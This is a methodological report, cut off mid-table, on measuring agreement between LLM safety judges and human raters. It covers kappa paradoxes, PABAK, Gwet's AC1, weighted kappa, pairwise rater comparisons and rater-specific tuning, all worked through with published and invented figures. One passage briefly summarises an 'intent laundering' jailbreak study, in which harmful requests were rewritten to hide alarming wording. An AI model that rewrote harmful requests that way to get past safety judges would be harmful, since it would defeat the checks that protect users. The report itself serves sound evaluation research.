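Published kappas vary a lot between item sets. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges on three benchmarks of general judging ability, and the average gap between raw agreement and kappa was 38.6 percentage points on one, 23.7 on another and 10.2 on the third. Readers can therefore infer little about kappa from an 85% agreement rate unless they know the benchmark.

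Solving the kappa formula for chance agreement can help show when a drop in kappa is not caused by the item mix. *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (2026), a study of AI-written reports on humanitarian emergencies, validated four judges on 100 human-labelled items. All four passed the study's bar of 0.7 on raw agreement, but only Gemini passed it on kappa. Gemini's kappa was 0.861 on items from professional reports and 0.730 on items from machine-written ones. Its raw agreement was 94% and 88%, so chance agreement was about 57% and 56% (own arithmetic). Chance agreement hardly changed, so Gemini's kappa fell because Gemini disagreed with people more often. The kappa of another judge, Luna, fell from 0.762 to 0.470 on the same items, which probably also reflects a real weakness on machine-written text, though the sample is small.

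Pooling batches can raise kappa. *CheckerBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that write tools to find bugs in code, compared a judge with the majority label of three raters in six batches of 100 items. The judge gave positive verdicts to about a quarter of the items in two batches and about 66–79% in the other four. The pooled kappa was 0.852, but the six separate kappas average 0.82 (own calculation from the published tables). The pooled figure is higher because it also reflects agreement about which batches have more positives, which is easier to reach than agreement about the items within a batch. Testing a safety judge on a mix of obvious attacks and harmless questions raises kappa in the same way.

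### The two paradoxes

*High agreement but low Kappa* (Feinstein and Cicchetti, 1990) describes two awkward features of kappa. The first, the prevalence effect, is that kappa can be low even when agreement is high, if one label is much more common than the other. The 5% batch above is an example. The effect also explains the low kappa between the two automated criteria in Broadwater and Broadwater's study, where chance agreement was about 98% (own arithmetic).

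Kappa is exactly zero whenever one annotator gives every item the same label. If B never flags anything, the observed agreement and the expected agreement Pe both equal the share of items that A passes. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), which collects reports of AI harms from social media, gives kappas of 0.000 for subsets where one of two annotators used only the dominant label. A zero of this kind means that the labels contain no evidence that the annotator can tell the two kinds of item apart, but it does not prove that the annotator was careless.

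The second paradox is that, for a fixed amount of observed agreement, kappa is *higher* when two labellers have different flag rates than when they have the same one. *A formal proof of a paradox associated with Cohen's kappa* (2010) proves that this holds in general. In the running example, A and B disagree on 20 responses, all flagged by A, and kappa is 0.545. If each had flagged ten that the other passed, observed agreement would still be 0.80, but kappa would be 0.524 (invented numbers). Different thresholds still lower kappa overall, as shown earlier. B's leniency lowers raw agreement by 20 points, and the correction for chance offsets only a little of that loss, because two people with different flag rates would agree less often by chance.

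Byrt, Bishop and Carlin put both effects into one equation in *Bias, prevalence and kappa* (1993). Their prevalence index, PI, is the share of items that both call unsafe minus the share that both call safe. Their bias index, BI, is the difference between the two flag rates. Then

kappa = (2Po − 1 − PI² + BI²) / (1 − PI² + BI²)

For A and B, PI is 0.20 − 0.60 = −0.40 and BI is 0.20, so kappa is (0.60 − 0.16 + 0.04) / (1 − 0.16 + 0.04) = 0.48 / 0.88, which is 0.55 again. If Po stays fixed, an uneven mix of items lowers kappa and a difference in strictness between the raters raises it.

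Whether the second effect is a flaw depends on what chance agreement should mean. William Scott's coefficient pi, proposed in 1955, averages the two flag rates before computing chance agreement, and it gives 0.524 for A and B. Cohen objected that people who use the categories at different rates really do disagree, so he kept each labeller's own rate. Krippendorff's alpha, a related score for any number of raters, pools the rates as pi does. For judges, the choice between kappa and pi rarely matters much, because the two differ noticeably only when the flag rates are far apart, and in that case it is better to compare the flag rates directly.

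### Prevalence-adjusted kappa

Byrt, Bishop and Carlin corrected for this by setting both indices to zero, which reduces kappa to 2Po − 1, the prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK). PABAK assumes that the two labels are equally common and that neither labeller is stricter. *Reading Between The Lines* (2026) explains that chance agreement becomes 1/k when there are k labels.

One objection to PABAK is that it contains no information beyond the raw agreement. *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening* (2026) presents this as an advantage, because it means PABAK is unaffected by prevalence. But in the batch where the rater flags 5% of items, a judge that never flags anything agrees with the rater on 95% of them, which gives a PABAK of 0.90. *Reading Between The Lines*, a study of simulated legal behaviour, treats a PABAK of 0.70 or more as strong agreement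 between humans and the judge. With two labels, that threshold is equivalent to 85% raw agreement, so a judge that is useless for safety could pass.

PABAK adjusts for bias only by taking the raters' flag rates out of the chance term. It still counts A and B's 20 disagreements, so despite the name "bias-adjusted", their score of 0.60 still reflects the effect of one rater being stricter.

### Gwet's AC1

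The most popular alternative rests on a different idea of chance. Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, assumes that raters know the right answer for most items and guess on the rest. Agreement by chance can then happen only where at least one of them guesses. On such an item Gwet puts the probability of agreement at 1/2. The probability that someone guesses is unknown, so Gwet approximates it with 4f(1 − f), where f is the average of the two flag rates. This is 1 when half of the labels are "unsafe" and falls to 0 when one label takes over. Multiplying the two gives

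Pe = 2f(1 − f)

and the coefficient, AC1, then uses the same outer formula as kappa. As one label becomes rare, chance agreement goes to 1 in kappa but to 0 in AC1, so on skewed data the two can part company completely.

In Gwet's main example, two raters classify 125 people as having a trait or not. Both say yes for 118 people, one rater alone says yes for five, the other alone says yes for two, and they never both say no. They agree 94.4% of the time, but Scott's pi is −0.03 and kappa is −0.02, while AC1 is 0.94 (kappa and AC1 are my own calculations). Gwet regards the low values as very hard to justify. But if "no" stood for "unsafe", the two raters would have flagged seven responses between them without agreeing on any. Agreement would still be excellent by AC1, but it would be useless to anyone who needed to find the unsafe responses.

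| Invented comparison | Agreement | Kappa | PABAK | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters A and B | 80% | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| 90/90 judge, rater flags 50% | 90% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 90/90 judge, rater flags 5% | 90% | 0.43 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Judge that never flags, rater flags 5% | 95% | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

The last two rows show a serious problem with choosing a safety judge by PABAK or AC1. Both coefficients are higher for the judge that never flags anything than for the one that catches 90% of what the rater flags.

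Gwet's simulations favour AC1. When 95% of items had the trait and each rater guessed on 5% of them, kappa averaged 32–39% below the true reliability and AC1 less than 1% below. But the simulated raters either know the answer or guess at random, as AC1 assumes. A rater who is consistently stricter than the others does neither, so these simulations are weak evidence about annotator-specific bias. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) summarises work by Konstantinidis and colleagues, whose own simulations found that AC1 often varies less from sample to sample than several versions of kappa, but lower variance doesn't show that AC1 measures the right quantity.

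*Multi-Label Agreement* makes the more general point that chance agreement is a modelling choice, not an observed quantity. It cites Vach and Gerke's objection that replacing kappa with AC1 changes the model instead of repairing the estimate. If so, readers should not judge an AC1 of 0.8 by cut-offs devised for kappa.

### Weighted kappa

When a judge gives scores and not just two labels, ordinary kappa treats a 4 against a 5 as just as bad as a 1 against a 5. Cohen (1968), in *Weighted kappa*, introduced a version that gives partial credit. Each disagreement gets a penalty that grows with its size, and

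weighted kappa = 1 − (average penalty observed / average penalty expected by chance)

Linear weights use the distance between the two scores as the penalty, and quadratic weights use its square. This choice can change kappa substantially. In an invented example, a rater scores 100 responses for harm, giving 25 of them each score from 2 to 5, and a judge scores every response exactly one point lower. Ordinary kappa is −0.23, linear weighted kappa is 0.33 and quadratic weighted kappa is 0.71. The judge puts the responses in the same order as the rater but is more lenient. If a score of 3 or more counts as unsafe, the rater flags 75 responses and the judge flags 50, a gap that would be hard to predict from a weighted kappa of 0.71.

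Weighted kappa also needs labels with a real order, and safety labels often have none. *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested models in 12 South Asian languages, with GPT-4o as the judge labelling each response safe, unsafe, refusal or ambiguous. Kappa between the judge and human raters was 0.64. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri acknowledge that their labels are not strictly ordered, but they ranked them unsafe, ambiguous, refusal, safe to calculate a weighted kappa, which was 0.67. They suggest that many of the disagreements are therefore borderline cases and not signs of an unreliable judge. A rise of 0.03 seems weak evidence for that. Their ordering also counts it as a small disagreement when the judge labels a refusal safe, though confusing those two labels has little to do with how harmful a response is.

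### Recent advice on judges

Researchers who validate judges disagree about whether to use kappa when labels are imbalanced. *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis* (2026) uses AC1 as its main measure because kappa collapses under imbalance, and *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) leaves kappa out of its validation table for the same reason. But *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), which grades replies to users who show signs of psychosis, chose kappa because it handles imbalance well.

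Both sides are partly right about whether kappa handles imbalanced labels. A judge cannot earn a good kappa by always giving the common label, but a judge's kappa does change with the mix of items even when its error rates stay constant. The first property seems more important for safety, since harmful responses are often rare and a judge that misses them is dangerous. Dropping kappa because it came out low removes the one number that might have revealed such a judge.

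A more common approach is to report several measures. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports Krippendorff's alpha, kappa for each pair of judges and raw agreement, so that readers can distinguish erratic judging from the effect of skewed labels. *Move Fast and Mend Things* reports raw agreement, kappa and AC1. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to agreement measures in language research, notes that other studies with extreme imbalance have also reported AC1 alongside kappa. Reporting several measures is better than picking one, but readers can't tell from the values alone why the measures conflict.

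*Balanced Accuracy* (2025) argues that agreement coefficients are the wrong tool for choosing a judge. If the correct labels are known, what matters is how often the judge is right, and correcting for chance is irrelevant. The paper recommends balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, or equivalently Youden's J, which is sensitivity + specificity − 1. The 90/90 judge has a J of 0.80 in both batches, and the judge that never flags anything has a J of 0. When judge and rater have the same flag rate, kappa equals J (own derivation), so most of kappa's problems on skewed batches come from a judge that flags more or less often than the rater.

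J is probably the best single number for comparing judges across batches, but it assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same from batch to batch, and both will fall if a batch has more borderline responses. Calculating J also requires treating one rater's labels as the truth, and that choice changes J but not kappa, which is 0.55 in this example. If A's labels are the truth, B catches 20 of 40 unsafe responses and raises no false alarms, so J is 0.50. If B's labels are the truth, A catches all 20 unsafe responses but wrongly flags 20 of the other 80, so J is 0.75.

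### What to print beside each kappa

Most of these disputes would matter less if papers printed the two-by-two table. From its four counts a reader can compute kappa, PABAK, AC1, sensitivity, specificity and the highest kappa possible. Papers should also print both flag rates next to the table, because they show at a glance whether one rater is stricter. If space is short, a paper can instead print the number of items, the raw agreement (Po) and the two flag rates (p and q). With two labels, the share of items that both raters flag is (Po + p + q − 1) / 2, and the other cells follow from it (own derivation).

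*CheckerBench* helpfully lists the four counts in the agreement table for each of its six batches, along with the chance agreement behind the pooled kappa. The judge gave 334 positive verdicts and the human majority 332, and the disagreements split 23 to 21 (own count), so the judge was about as strict as the majority overall. A strict rater and a lenient one can still cancel out in a majority label, which is a reason to print the table for each rater as well.

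Papers should state the direction of the disagreements, because it indicates whether changing a threshold could help. A 20 to 0 split suggests that one rater is stricter than the other, unlike an 11 to 11 split. McNemar's test, which StatsDirect's software includes in a general form, checks whether a split is more lopsided than chance would produce. Researchers should report the direction separately for each condition they compare, as Chen and colleagues did for the versions of their image attack, because pooling the results can hide differences that run in opposite directions.

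Readers can also use the direction of disagreement between raters to tell whether a headline result is too high or too low. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) checks references written by AI agents. Its judge and human rater agreed on 80.4% of 521 fields, with a kappa of 0.67. The published table shows that the judge was harsher than the human, so the study's error rates are probably somewhat too high. Substituting the human's labels on those fields changed overall accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points.

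## Comparing the judge with each rater separately

When several raters label the same items, researchers can treat the judge as another rater and calculate agreement for every pair. These pairwise scores show whether the judge agrees about equally with everyone or mostly with one person, which cannot be seen from a single pooled kappa.

### Reading the pairwise table

With three raters and a judge, there are six pairs to compare. Three match the judge with a rater, and three match two raters with each other. With six raters and a judge, there are 21 pairs. Every pair should be compared on the same items, because kappa changes with the mix of items.

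The table below gives invented kappas for a judge and three raters, P, Q and R.

| Pattern (invented) | Judge–P | Judge–Q | Judge–R | P–Q | P–R | Q–R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even agreement | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| One high value | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| One low value | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| Judge closest to everyone | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.63 |

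If the judge agrees equally with each rater, it can't be distinguished from a fourth rater using the table alone. That is usually the best result a developer can hope for, although all four labellers could still share a mistake. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) may be an example of even agreement. Its judge agreed with people on 95–96% of 100 examples, with kappas of 0.90 to 0.92, but it only had to decide whether a response matched a reference answer, which is easier than deciding whether a response is harmful.

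In the row with one high value, the judge's agreement with P is 0.92, while P's agreement with Q and R is about 0.66. The judge and P must share something that Q and R do not, such as a threshold or a reading of the rubric. We would expect this if P had written the judge's instructions, though the judge's default reading could also resemble P's by coincidence.

R disagrees with P and Q as much as with the judge, so R is the unusual one. Readers could easily mistake the one low value in the row for a problem with the judge. The table cannot show whether R is careless or is the only rater who read the rubric correctly.

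Published tables often omit the agreement between raters, but readers can sometimes work out limits for it. With two labels, P and Q can differ only on items where the judge disagrees with one of them. If the judge agrees with each on 95% of items, P and Q must agree with each other on at least 90% (own derivation).

### Six raters in three pairs

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *EUDAIMONIA*, tested whether chatbots flatter users, claim human experiences or otherwise encourage unhealthy attachment. Their judge, Claude Opus 4.6, decided whether each response broke a particular rule. To check the judge, they split six raters into three pairs, and each pair labelled its own batch of 30 responses. The pooled kappa was 0.71 between judge and raters and 0.76 between raters. They concluded that the judge agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other.

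The separate values look less uniform. The last three columns below are own calculations from the published percentages.

| Raters | Judge's kappa with each | Raters' kappa with each other | Responses on which the raters differ | Judge's side on those | Judge contradicts both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 and A2 | 0.77 and 0.43 | 0.70 | 4 | A1 four times | 3 |
| A3 and A4 | 0.86 and 0.80 | 0.93 | 1 | A3 once | 2 |
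| A5 and A6 | 0.71 and 0.63 | 0.63 | 5 | A5 three times, A6 twice | 2 |

In the first batch, the judge's labels seem close to A1's and far from A2's, even though A1 and A2 agreed fairly well with each other. In the second, the two raters agreed with each other more than either agreed with the judge. In the third, the judge agreed with each rater about as much as the raters agreed with each other.

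The counts follow from simple bookkeeping. When two raters agree on an item, the judge disagrees with both of them or with neither. When they differ, it disagrees with exactly one. So

judge's disagreements with the two raters, added together = 2 × (items on which the judge contradicts both) + (items on which the raters differ)

The judge disagreed with A1 on three responses and with A2 on seven, for a total of ten disagreements. The raters differed from each other on four responses, and each of those accounts for one disagreement. The other six must come from three responses where the judge contradicted both raters. Those three are all of its disagreements with A1, so it sided with A1 on all four responses where the raters differed. Those four responses account for the whole gap between 0.77 and 0.43.

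The seven responses on which the judge contradicted both raters may matter more to a developer, because one rater's habits cannot explain them. In a second study, Huang and colleagues collected 180 new responses, 20 for each of nine rules, again with two raters for each response. Raters agreed with each other on 86.7% of responses (kappa 0.73) and with the judge on 82.2% (kappa 0.65). By the same method, the judge contradicted both raters on 20 of the 156 responses where they agreed (own calculation).

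Those 20 were spread unevenly across the rules. On flattery, the raters agreed on 18 responses, and the judge contradicted them on five. On whether a chatbot presents itself as having emotions, they agreed on 17, and the judge contradicted them on none. The raters seem to share an idea of excessive praise that the judge lacks. This is a fault in the judge that would probably still appear if a different rater were chosen. The second study reports results by rule, not by rater, so we cannot tell from it whether the gap between A1 and A2 would recur.

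### How little 30 items can show

A kappa from 30 items is very imprecise. If n is the number of items, an approximate standard error is

standard error = √[Po(1 − Po) / n] / (1 − Pe)

The judge and A5 agreed on 86.7% of 30 responses, with a kappa of 0.71, which implies chance agreement of about 0.54. The standard error of kappa is 0.062 / 0.46, or about 0.14, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.45 to 0.97 (own calculation), or from mediocre to almost perfect agreement. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 would take about 220 responses.

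With more raters, it is more likely that one will look unusual by chance. If all six raters had the same true kappa of 0.71 with the judge, the highest and lowest estimates would still differ by about 0.34 on average (own calculation, treating the estimates as independent). The highest and lowest published values, for A3 and A2, differ by 0.43, and chance could explain most of that gap.

Comparing A1 with A2 is easier than comparing A2 with A3, because A1 and A2 labelled the same responses. Only the four responses they labelled differently can show which of them the judge resembles more. The judge agreed with A1 on all four, but this is weak evidence that it favours A1, because a judge with no preference would agree with the same rater on all four one time in eight.

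The effective sample size for this question is therefore the number of items on which the raters differ. If a judge's true rate of agreement with one rater on these items is 75%, researchers would need about 30 of them for an 80% chance of detecting the preference. If raters differ on 13% of responses, as A1 and A2 did, researchers would have to label about 225 responses to find that many (own calculation).

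### The paired bootstrap

For kappas, or for labels with more than two values, researchers can estimate the uncertainty by resampling the items they have. The method is called a paired bootstrap:

1. Put each item in its own row, with the judge's label and every rater's label.
2. Draw rows at random, putting each one back after drawing it, until the new table is as long as the original.
3. In the new table, calculate the judge's kappa with each of two raters and subtract one from the other.
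4. Repeat this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the differences form the interval.

Every draw keeps an item's labels together. A confusing response that lowers both kappas therefore lowers them in the same draw, and much of its effect cancels when one kappa is subtracted from the other. Resampling each rater's items separately would prevent this cancellation and usually make the interval too wide. If several items come from one prompt, researchers should draw whole prompts, because related items carry less information than the same number of unrelated ones.

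The bootstrap can mislead when the raters differ on very few items. The judge's raw agreement with A1 was 13 percentage points higher than with A2, and a paired bootstrap gives an interval of about 3 to 27 points for this difference (own calculation). The interval excludes zero, but the data contain no response on which the judge agreed with A2 but not A1, so no resample can contain one either. The one-in-eight calculation is more reliable here.

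Researchers could also resample raters to account for differences between people, but two or three raters are a small pool to draw from.

### One rater who overturns more verdicts

*Dialectics of Alignment* (Hashemzadeh, Huang and colleagues, 2026) had a larger sample for each rater. It tested SafeMoE, a method for getting language models to answer sensitive questions safely without simply refusing, and used GPT-4o as the judge. Three of the paper's authors labelled 152 responses, half of which the judge had classified as safe and half as unsafe.

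| Rater | "Unsafe" verdicts overturned, of 76 | "Safe" verdicts overturned, of 76 | Kappa with the judge (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 1 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 5 | 0 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 15 | 3 | 0.76 |

The difference between 15 and 5 overturned verdicts is probably not due to chance. An exact test gives a p-value of at most 0.04 (own calculation), however much the two raters' objections overlapped. This p-value slightly overstates the evidence because the test compares the two raters who differed most.

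Rater 3 overturned more "unsafe" verdicts and also more "safe" ones, though three responses are very few. A more lenient rater would overturn more "unsafe" verdicts but fewer "safe" ones, so leniency alone doesn't explain the pattern. Perhaps this rater read part of the rubric differently or made more mistakes.

Hashemzadeh and colleagues do not report how often the raters agreed with each other, but the limits described earlier imply that raters 1 and 2 differed on at most 13 responses, while raters 2 and 3 differed on at least 13 (own calculation). This fits the pattern in which one rater differs from everyone else, including the judge. It does not show that the other two are right, especially since all three helped write the paper and may share assumptions about what counts as safe.

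The overturned verdicts also allow a rough check on the study's main result. The judge rated 17.4% of the base model's responses safe, compared with 90.8% for the largest version of SafeMoE, a gain of 73 percentage points. If each rater's overturn rates applied equally to both models, the gain would be 66 points by rater 1's standard, 69 by rater 2's and 56 by rater 3's (own calculation). SafeMoE would still be much safer than the base model, but the size of the improvement depends noticeably on the rater. Most of the reduction in the gain comes from the base model, because it has far more "unsafe" verdicts to overturn.

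### A judge outside the range of its raters

A judge can also be stricter or more lenient than every person on the panel. *PSYCHOSAFE* (Barmina, Torrielli et al., 2026) studied refusals that offer support to people who ask about subjects such as suicide or violence. Three candidate judges and two raters (a PhD student in psychology and a student of business informatics) scored the same 50 answers on four criteria. Two criteria were yes-or-no questions about whether the answer refused the request and whether it pointed to outside help. The other two, psychological grounding and relevance to the user's situation, were scored from 1 to 5.

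| Candidate judge | Overall kappa with one rater | Overall kappa with the psychology student |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| GLM 4.7 | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.56 | 0.43 |

The judges rank in the same order on both raters' labels, and Barmina and colleagues chose Qwen. This is only mildly reassuring, because three judges can be ordered in just six ways and Qwen leads GLM by only 0.03 with one of the raters.

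The overall kappas also combine criteria on which the two raters agreed to very different degrees. Their kappa with each other was 0.85 on refusal and 0.89 on outside help, but 0.20 on psychological grounding and 0.29 on relevance. Qwen's kappa with each rater was also low on grounding, at 0.26 for one and 0.18 for the psychology student.

The judge, Qwen, also gave higher grounding scores than both raters, by an average of 0.56 points over one and 0.94 points over the other. The raters' averages therefore differed by 0.38 points (own arithmetic). Copying either rater's strictness could not have produced scores higher than both.

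Barmina and colleagues suggest that the raters compared answers with psychological theory in general, while the judge considered what was reasonable for a very short request. They think this fits the larger gap between the judge and the psychology student, but they did not test it, and the paper is inconsistent about which rater was that student. More concretely, one rater gave low scores to short refusals that were mostly a safety statement and a list of resources, while the judge scored them highly. The rubric could state whether a list of helplines counts as psychological support.

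In Hashemzadeh and colleagues' study, GPT-4o was harsher than all three raters. It also scored how informative the safe responses were, from 1 to 10, and its average was 0.57, 0.81 and 0.93 points below theirs. A pairwise table should include these average differences next to each kappa, just as it should include flag rates when the only labels are "safe" and "unsafe".

### When the judge is closer to people than they are to each other

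Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Risk*, found higher agreement between judges and people than among people. They were studying reasoning traces, the text that some models write before their final answer, to see whether these contain harmful material that the answer leaves out. Two judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini Flash 3, scored text from 1 to 5 on each of 20 safety principles. Three people did the same for 80 samples. Li and colleagues counted scores of 4 or 5 as unsafe and averaged kappa over each type of pair:

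| Text | Two judges | Two people | A judge and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning traces | 0.717 | 0.623 | 0.708 |
| Final answers | 0.748 | 0.683 | 0.741 |

One possible reason is that the judges make fewer random errors. If three people are each right 90% of the time and make mistakes independently, any two of them agree on 82% of items, but a judge that is always right agrees with each of them on 90%.

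The judge's threshold may also fall between those of a strict and a lenient rater. In the earlier invented example, raters A and B had a kappa of only 0.55 with each other, while the middle judge had kappas of 0.78 with A and 0.74 with B. Such a judge is not necessarily more accurate than either rater, and the developer may or may not want a compromise between them.

One unusual rater could even produce the averages. Suppose a judge and two of the raters all have kappas of 0.79 with each other, while the third rater has 0.54 with everyone (invented numbers). The average kappa is then 0.62 between raters and 0.71 between the judge and the raters, almost exactly the published figures for reasoning traces. The judge's average is higher because the unusual rater is in two of the three human pairs but only one of the judge's three pairs. The judge is no closer to anyone than the two typical raters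 are.

The judges' kappa of 0.717 with each other does not fit this explanation neatly, because the explanation would require it to be lower than the judges' agreement with two of the people. Li and colleagues' heat maps of every pair are a better basis for deciding than the averages. The effective sample is also smaller than 1,600 scores per person, because those scores cover only 80 texts and the 20 scores of each text are not independent.

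With only two raters, a judge can agree with the raters more than they agree with each other, even if it resolves none of their disputes well. In Huang and colleagues' second study, the raters' kappa on emotional expression was 0.68, and the judge's kappa with them was 0.84. The judge matched the raters on all 17 responses where they agreed. On the other three, either label would have matched one of them. The 17 matches count in the judge's favor, but its higher kappa doesn't show whether it labeled the three disputed responses correctly.

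### Why a majority label flatters the judge

Researchers often compare the judge with the raters' majority label but compare the raters with each other in pairs. In an invented example, a judge matches the majority of three raters on 90% of items, while pairs of raters agree on 82%. Most of this gap arises because the majority label has fewer errors than any one person's labels, so it is weak evidence that the judge is better than a typical rater.

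Suppose again that three raters are each right 90% of the time, independently of each other, on items with two possible labels. The majority is right when all three are right, which happens 72.9% of the time, or when exactly two are, which happens 24.3% of the time. Together that is 97.2%. A judge that is also right 90% of the time matches this majority when both are right or both are wrong:

0.90 × 0.972 + 0.10 × 0.028 = 0.878

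| Comparison when everyone is right 90% of the time | Agreement (own derivation) |
|---|---|
| One rater with another | 82% |
| Judge with one rater | 82% |
| Judge with the majority of three raters | 88% |
| Rater with the majority of three, including that rater's vote | 91% |

The judge is as accurate as the raters, but it appears six points better when its 88% agreement with the majority is compared with their 82%. To reach 90% against the majority, it would need to be right about 92% of the time, so an apparent lead of eight points over the raters would be a real lead of about two. Comparing each rater with a majority that includes their own vote creates the opposite problem, because that vote is part of the reason the rater scores 91%.

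If the raters tend to make the same mistakes, a majority vote removes fewer errors, and the judge's advantage shrinks. If they differ only in their thresholds, the majority label is the middle rater's label, because the strict rater flags everything the middle rater flags and the lenient rater flags nothing the middle rater passes. A judge tuned to copy the middle rater would match the majority perfectly and seem to represent all three raters.

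An error of a few points matters more for some findings than for others. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) rewrote harmful requests to remove obviously alarming words while keeping the harmful purpose. The average attack success rate on the AdvBench dataset, as measured by their GPT-5.1 judge, rose from 3.86% to 87.54%. Slightly overestimating the judge's accuracy could not explain a rise that large. But the rates for Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 3.7 were 82.6% and 79.7%, and a judge that erred slightly more often on one model's style of answer could reverse their order.

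### Leaving out one rater at a time

A fairer comparison measures the judge and a human rater against the same set of other raters. Researchers set one rater aside and calculate that rater's average agreement with the others. They then calculate the judge's average agreement with those same raters on the same items, and take the difference between the two averages. Repeating this for each rater gives one difference per person.

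When one of four raters is omitted, the other three can also form a majority label. In the example where everyone is right 90% of the time, the judge and the omitted rater would each match that label on 88% of items. With only three raters, the remaining two may tie, so averaging over the separate pairs is simpler.

The individual differences are more informative than their average. In the invented explanation for Li and colleagues' result, the judge ties with each of the two typical raters and beats the unusual one by 0.25. Its average lead is 0.08, which could easily be mistaken for a slight lead over every rater. When every rater labels every item, this average always equals the judge's average kappa with people minus people's average kappa with each other (own derivation). Li and colleagues' comparison was therefore fair on average, unlike a comparison with a majority label.

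If one of the raters is also the tuning rater, researchers should not include that person's labels in the standard, because the judge, unlike the omitted raters, has already had a chance to learn them.

Huang and colleagues' published values allow the same calculation, although omitting one rater leaves only one to compare with:

| Rater left out | Remaining rater | Judge's kappa with the remaining rater | Omitted rater's kappa with the remaining rater | Judge's lead |
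|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | A2 | 0.43 | 0.70 | −0.27 |
| A2 | A1 | 0.77 | 0.70 | +0.07 |
| A3 | A4 | 0.80 | 0.93 | −0.13 |
| A4 | A3 | 0.86 | 0.93 | −0.07 |
| A5 | A6 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.00 |
| A6 | A5 | 0.71 | 0.63 | +0.08 |

The judge trails by 0.05 on average (own arithmetic), and with 30 responses per batch, none of the six differences is reliable on its own. In the largest, −0.27, the judge falls behind A1 only because it contradicted both raters on three responses. This gap does not show that the judge has picked up A1's habits at A2's expense, because the four responses on which it sided with A1 against A2 count equally against the judge and A1.

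## When a judge learns one rater's habits

A table of pairwise kappas can show that a judge agrees most with one rater, but not whether tuning caused this. To find out, researchers have to compare the judge's labels before and after tuning with those of raters who had no part in the tuning, on items the judge has not seen.

### New items and new raters

Developers usually guard against overfitting by testing the judge only on labelled items they have set aside, because memorising the tuning items doesn't help a judge with new ones. But often one person labels both sets. If that person is strict, the labels in both sets will be strict, and a judge that has learned to be strict will match the test labels.

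| | Labels from the tuning rater | Labels from other raters |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning items | Memorised labels and the rater's habits can both raise agreement | Memorised labels can still raise agreement, wherever the raters gave the same label |
| New items | Memorised labels no longer help, but the rater's habits do | Neither helps, so a gain has to come from something the raters share |

A judge has overfitted to items if its agreement is lower in the bottom row than in the top row. It has overfitted to a rater if tuning raised its agreement in the bottom-left cell but not in the bottom-right one. New items labelled by the tuning rater fill only the bottom-left cell, so testing on them can rule out overfitting to items but not to the rater.

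Even the bottom-right cell depends on who the other raters are. If they work on the same team as the tuning rater and have picked up the same habits, the test will count those habits as part of the shared standard.

### A worked example

Suppose developers tune a judge on rater A's labels and then test it on new items that A, B and C have all labelled. The table gives kappas for the untuned judge and for two possible results of the tuning.

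| Kappa on new items (invented) | With A | With B | With C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| After tuning, only A gains | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| After tuning, everyone gains | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

In the middle row, the judge gains 0.20 with A and 0.02 with B, and loses 0.02 with C. The mean gain with B and C is zero, so all of the improvement from tuning was specific to A. In the bottom row, the gains are 0.20, 0.17 and 0.18, so nearly all of the improvement carries over to B and C. A developer who had only A's labels would report the same rise in both cases, from 0.55 to 0.75 on new items.

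Real results will usually fall between these two. If B and C had each gained 0.10, half of the improvement would have carried over, and the developer might reasonably keep the tuned judge while looking for the habits it had learned.

With two labels, the place to look is the set of items on which the raters differ. Tuning changes the judge's label on some items. Where A and B agree, each change affects the judge's agreement with both of them equally. Where they differ, each change moves the judge closer to one and further from the other. So, counting gains in items,

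gain with A − gain with B = 2 × (changes towards A − changes towards B, on items where A and B differ)

Suppose the judge's agreement rises by 24 items with A and by 4 with B. (The numbers are invented, and the derivation is this report's own.) On the disputed items, the judge must then have made ten more changes towards A than towards B. Reading the responses where its label changed may be enough to find the habit, for example if most of them contain a warning followed by full instructions.

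### Why the untuned judge is needed

Without the scores from before tuning, kappas of 0.75, 0.56 and 0.50 are hard to interpret. If the untuned judge had scored 0.74, 0.57 and 0.51, tuning changed almost nothing, and the model already rated much as A did. If it had scored 0.75, 0.70 and 0.69, tuning left agreement with A unchanged and sharply reduced agreement with everyone else, which a developer who tracked only A's kappa would not notice.

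Both versions of the judge should label the same new items. Researchers can then use the paired bootstrap from the previous section, with both versions' labels in each row, to estimate the uncertainty of each gain and of the difference between gains.

A larger gain with A is still not proof that the judge learned A's habits, because A may simply make fewer mistakes. Suppose tuning teaches the judge only the shared standard, and that a rater matches this standard on a share *a* of items, making mistakes independently of the judge. With two labels,

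gain in agreement with the rater = gain in the judge's accuracy × (2a − 1)

If the judge's accuracy rises from 80% to 95%, its agreement rises by 14.4 points with a rater who is right 98% of the time and by 10.5 points with one who is right 85% of the time (this report's own derivation, using invented accuracy figures). Agreement rises more with the more accurate rater even though the judge has not learned either rater's habits.

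Tuning a second copy of the judge on B separates the two explanations:

| Gain in kappa on new items (invented) | With A | With B |
|---|---|---|
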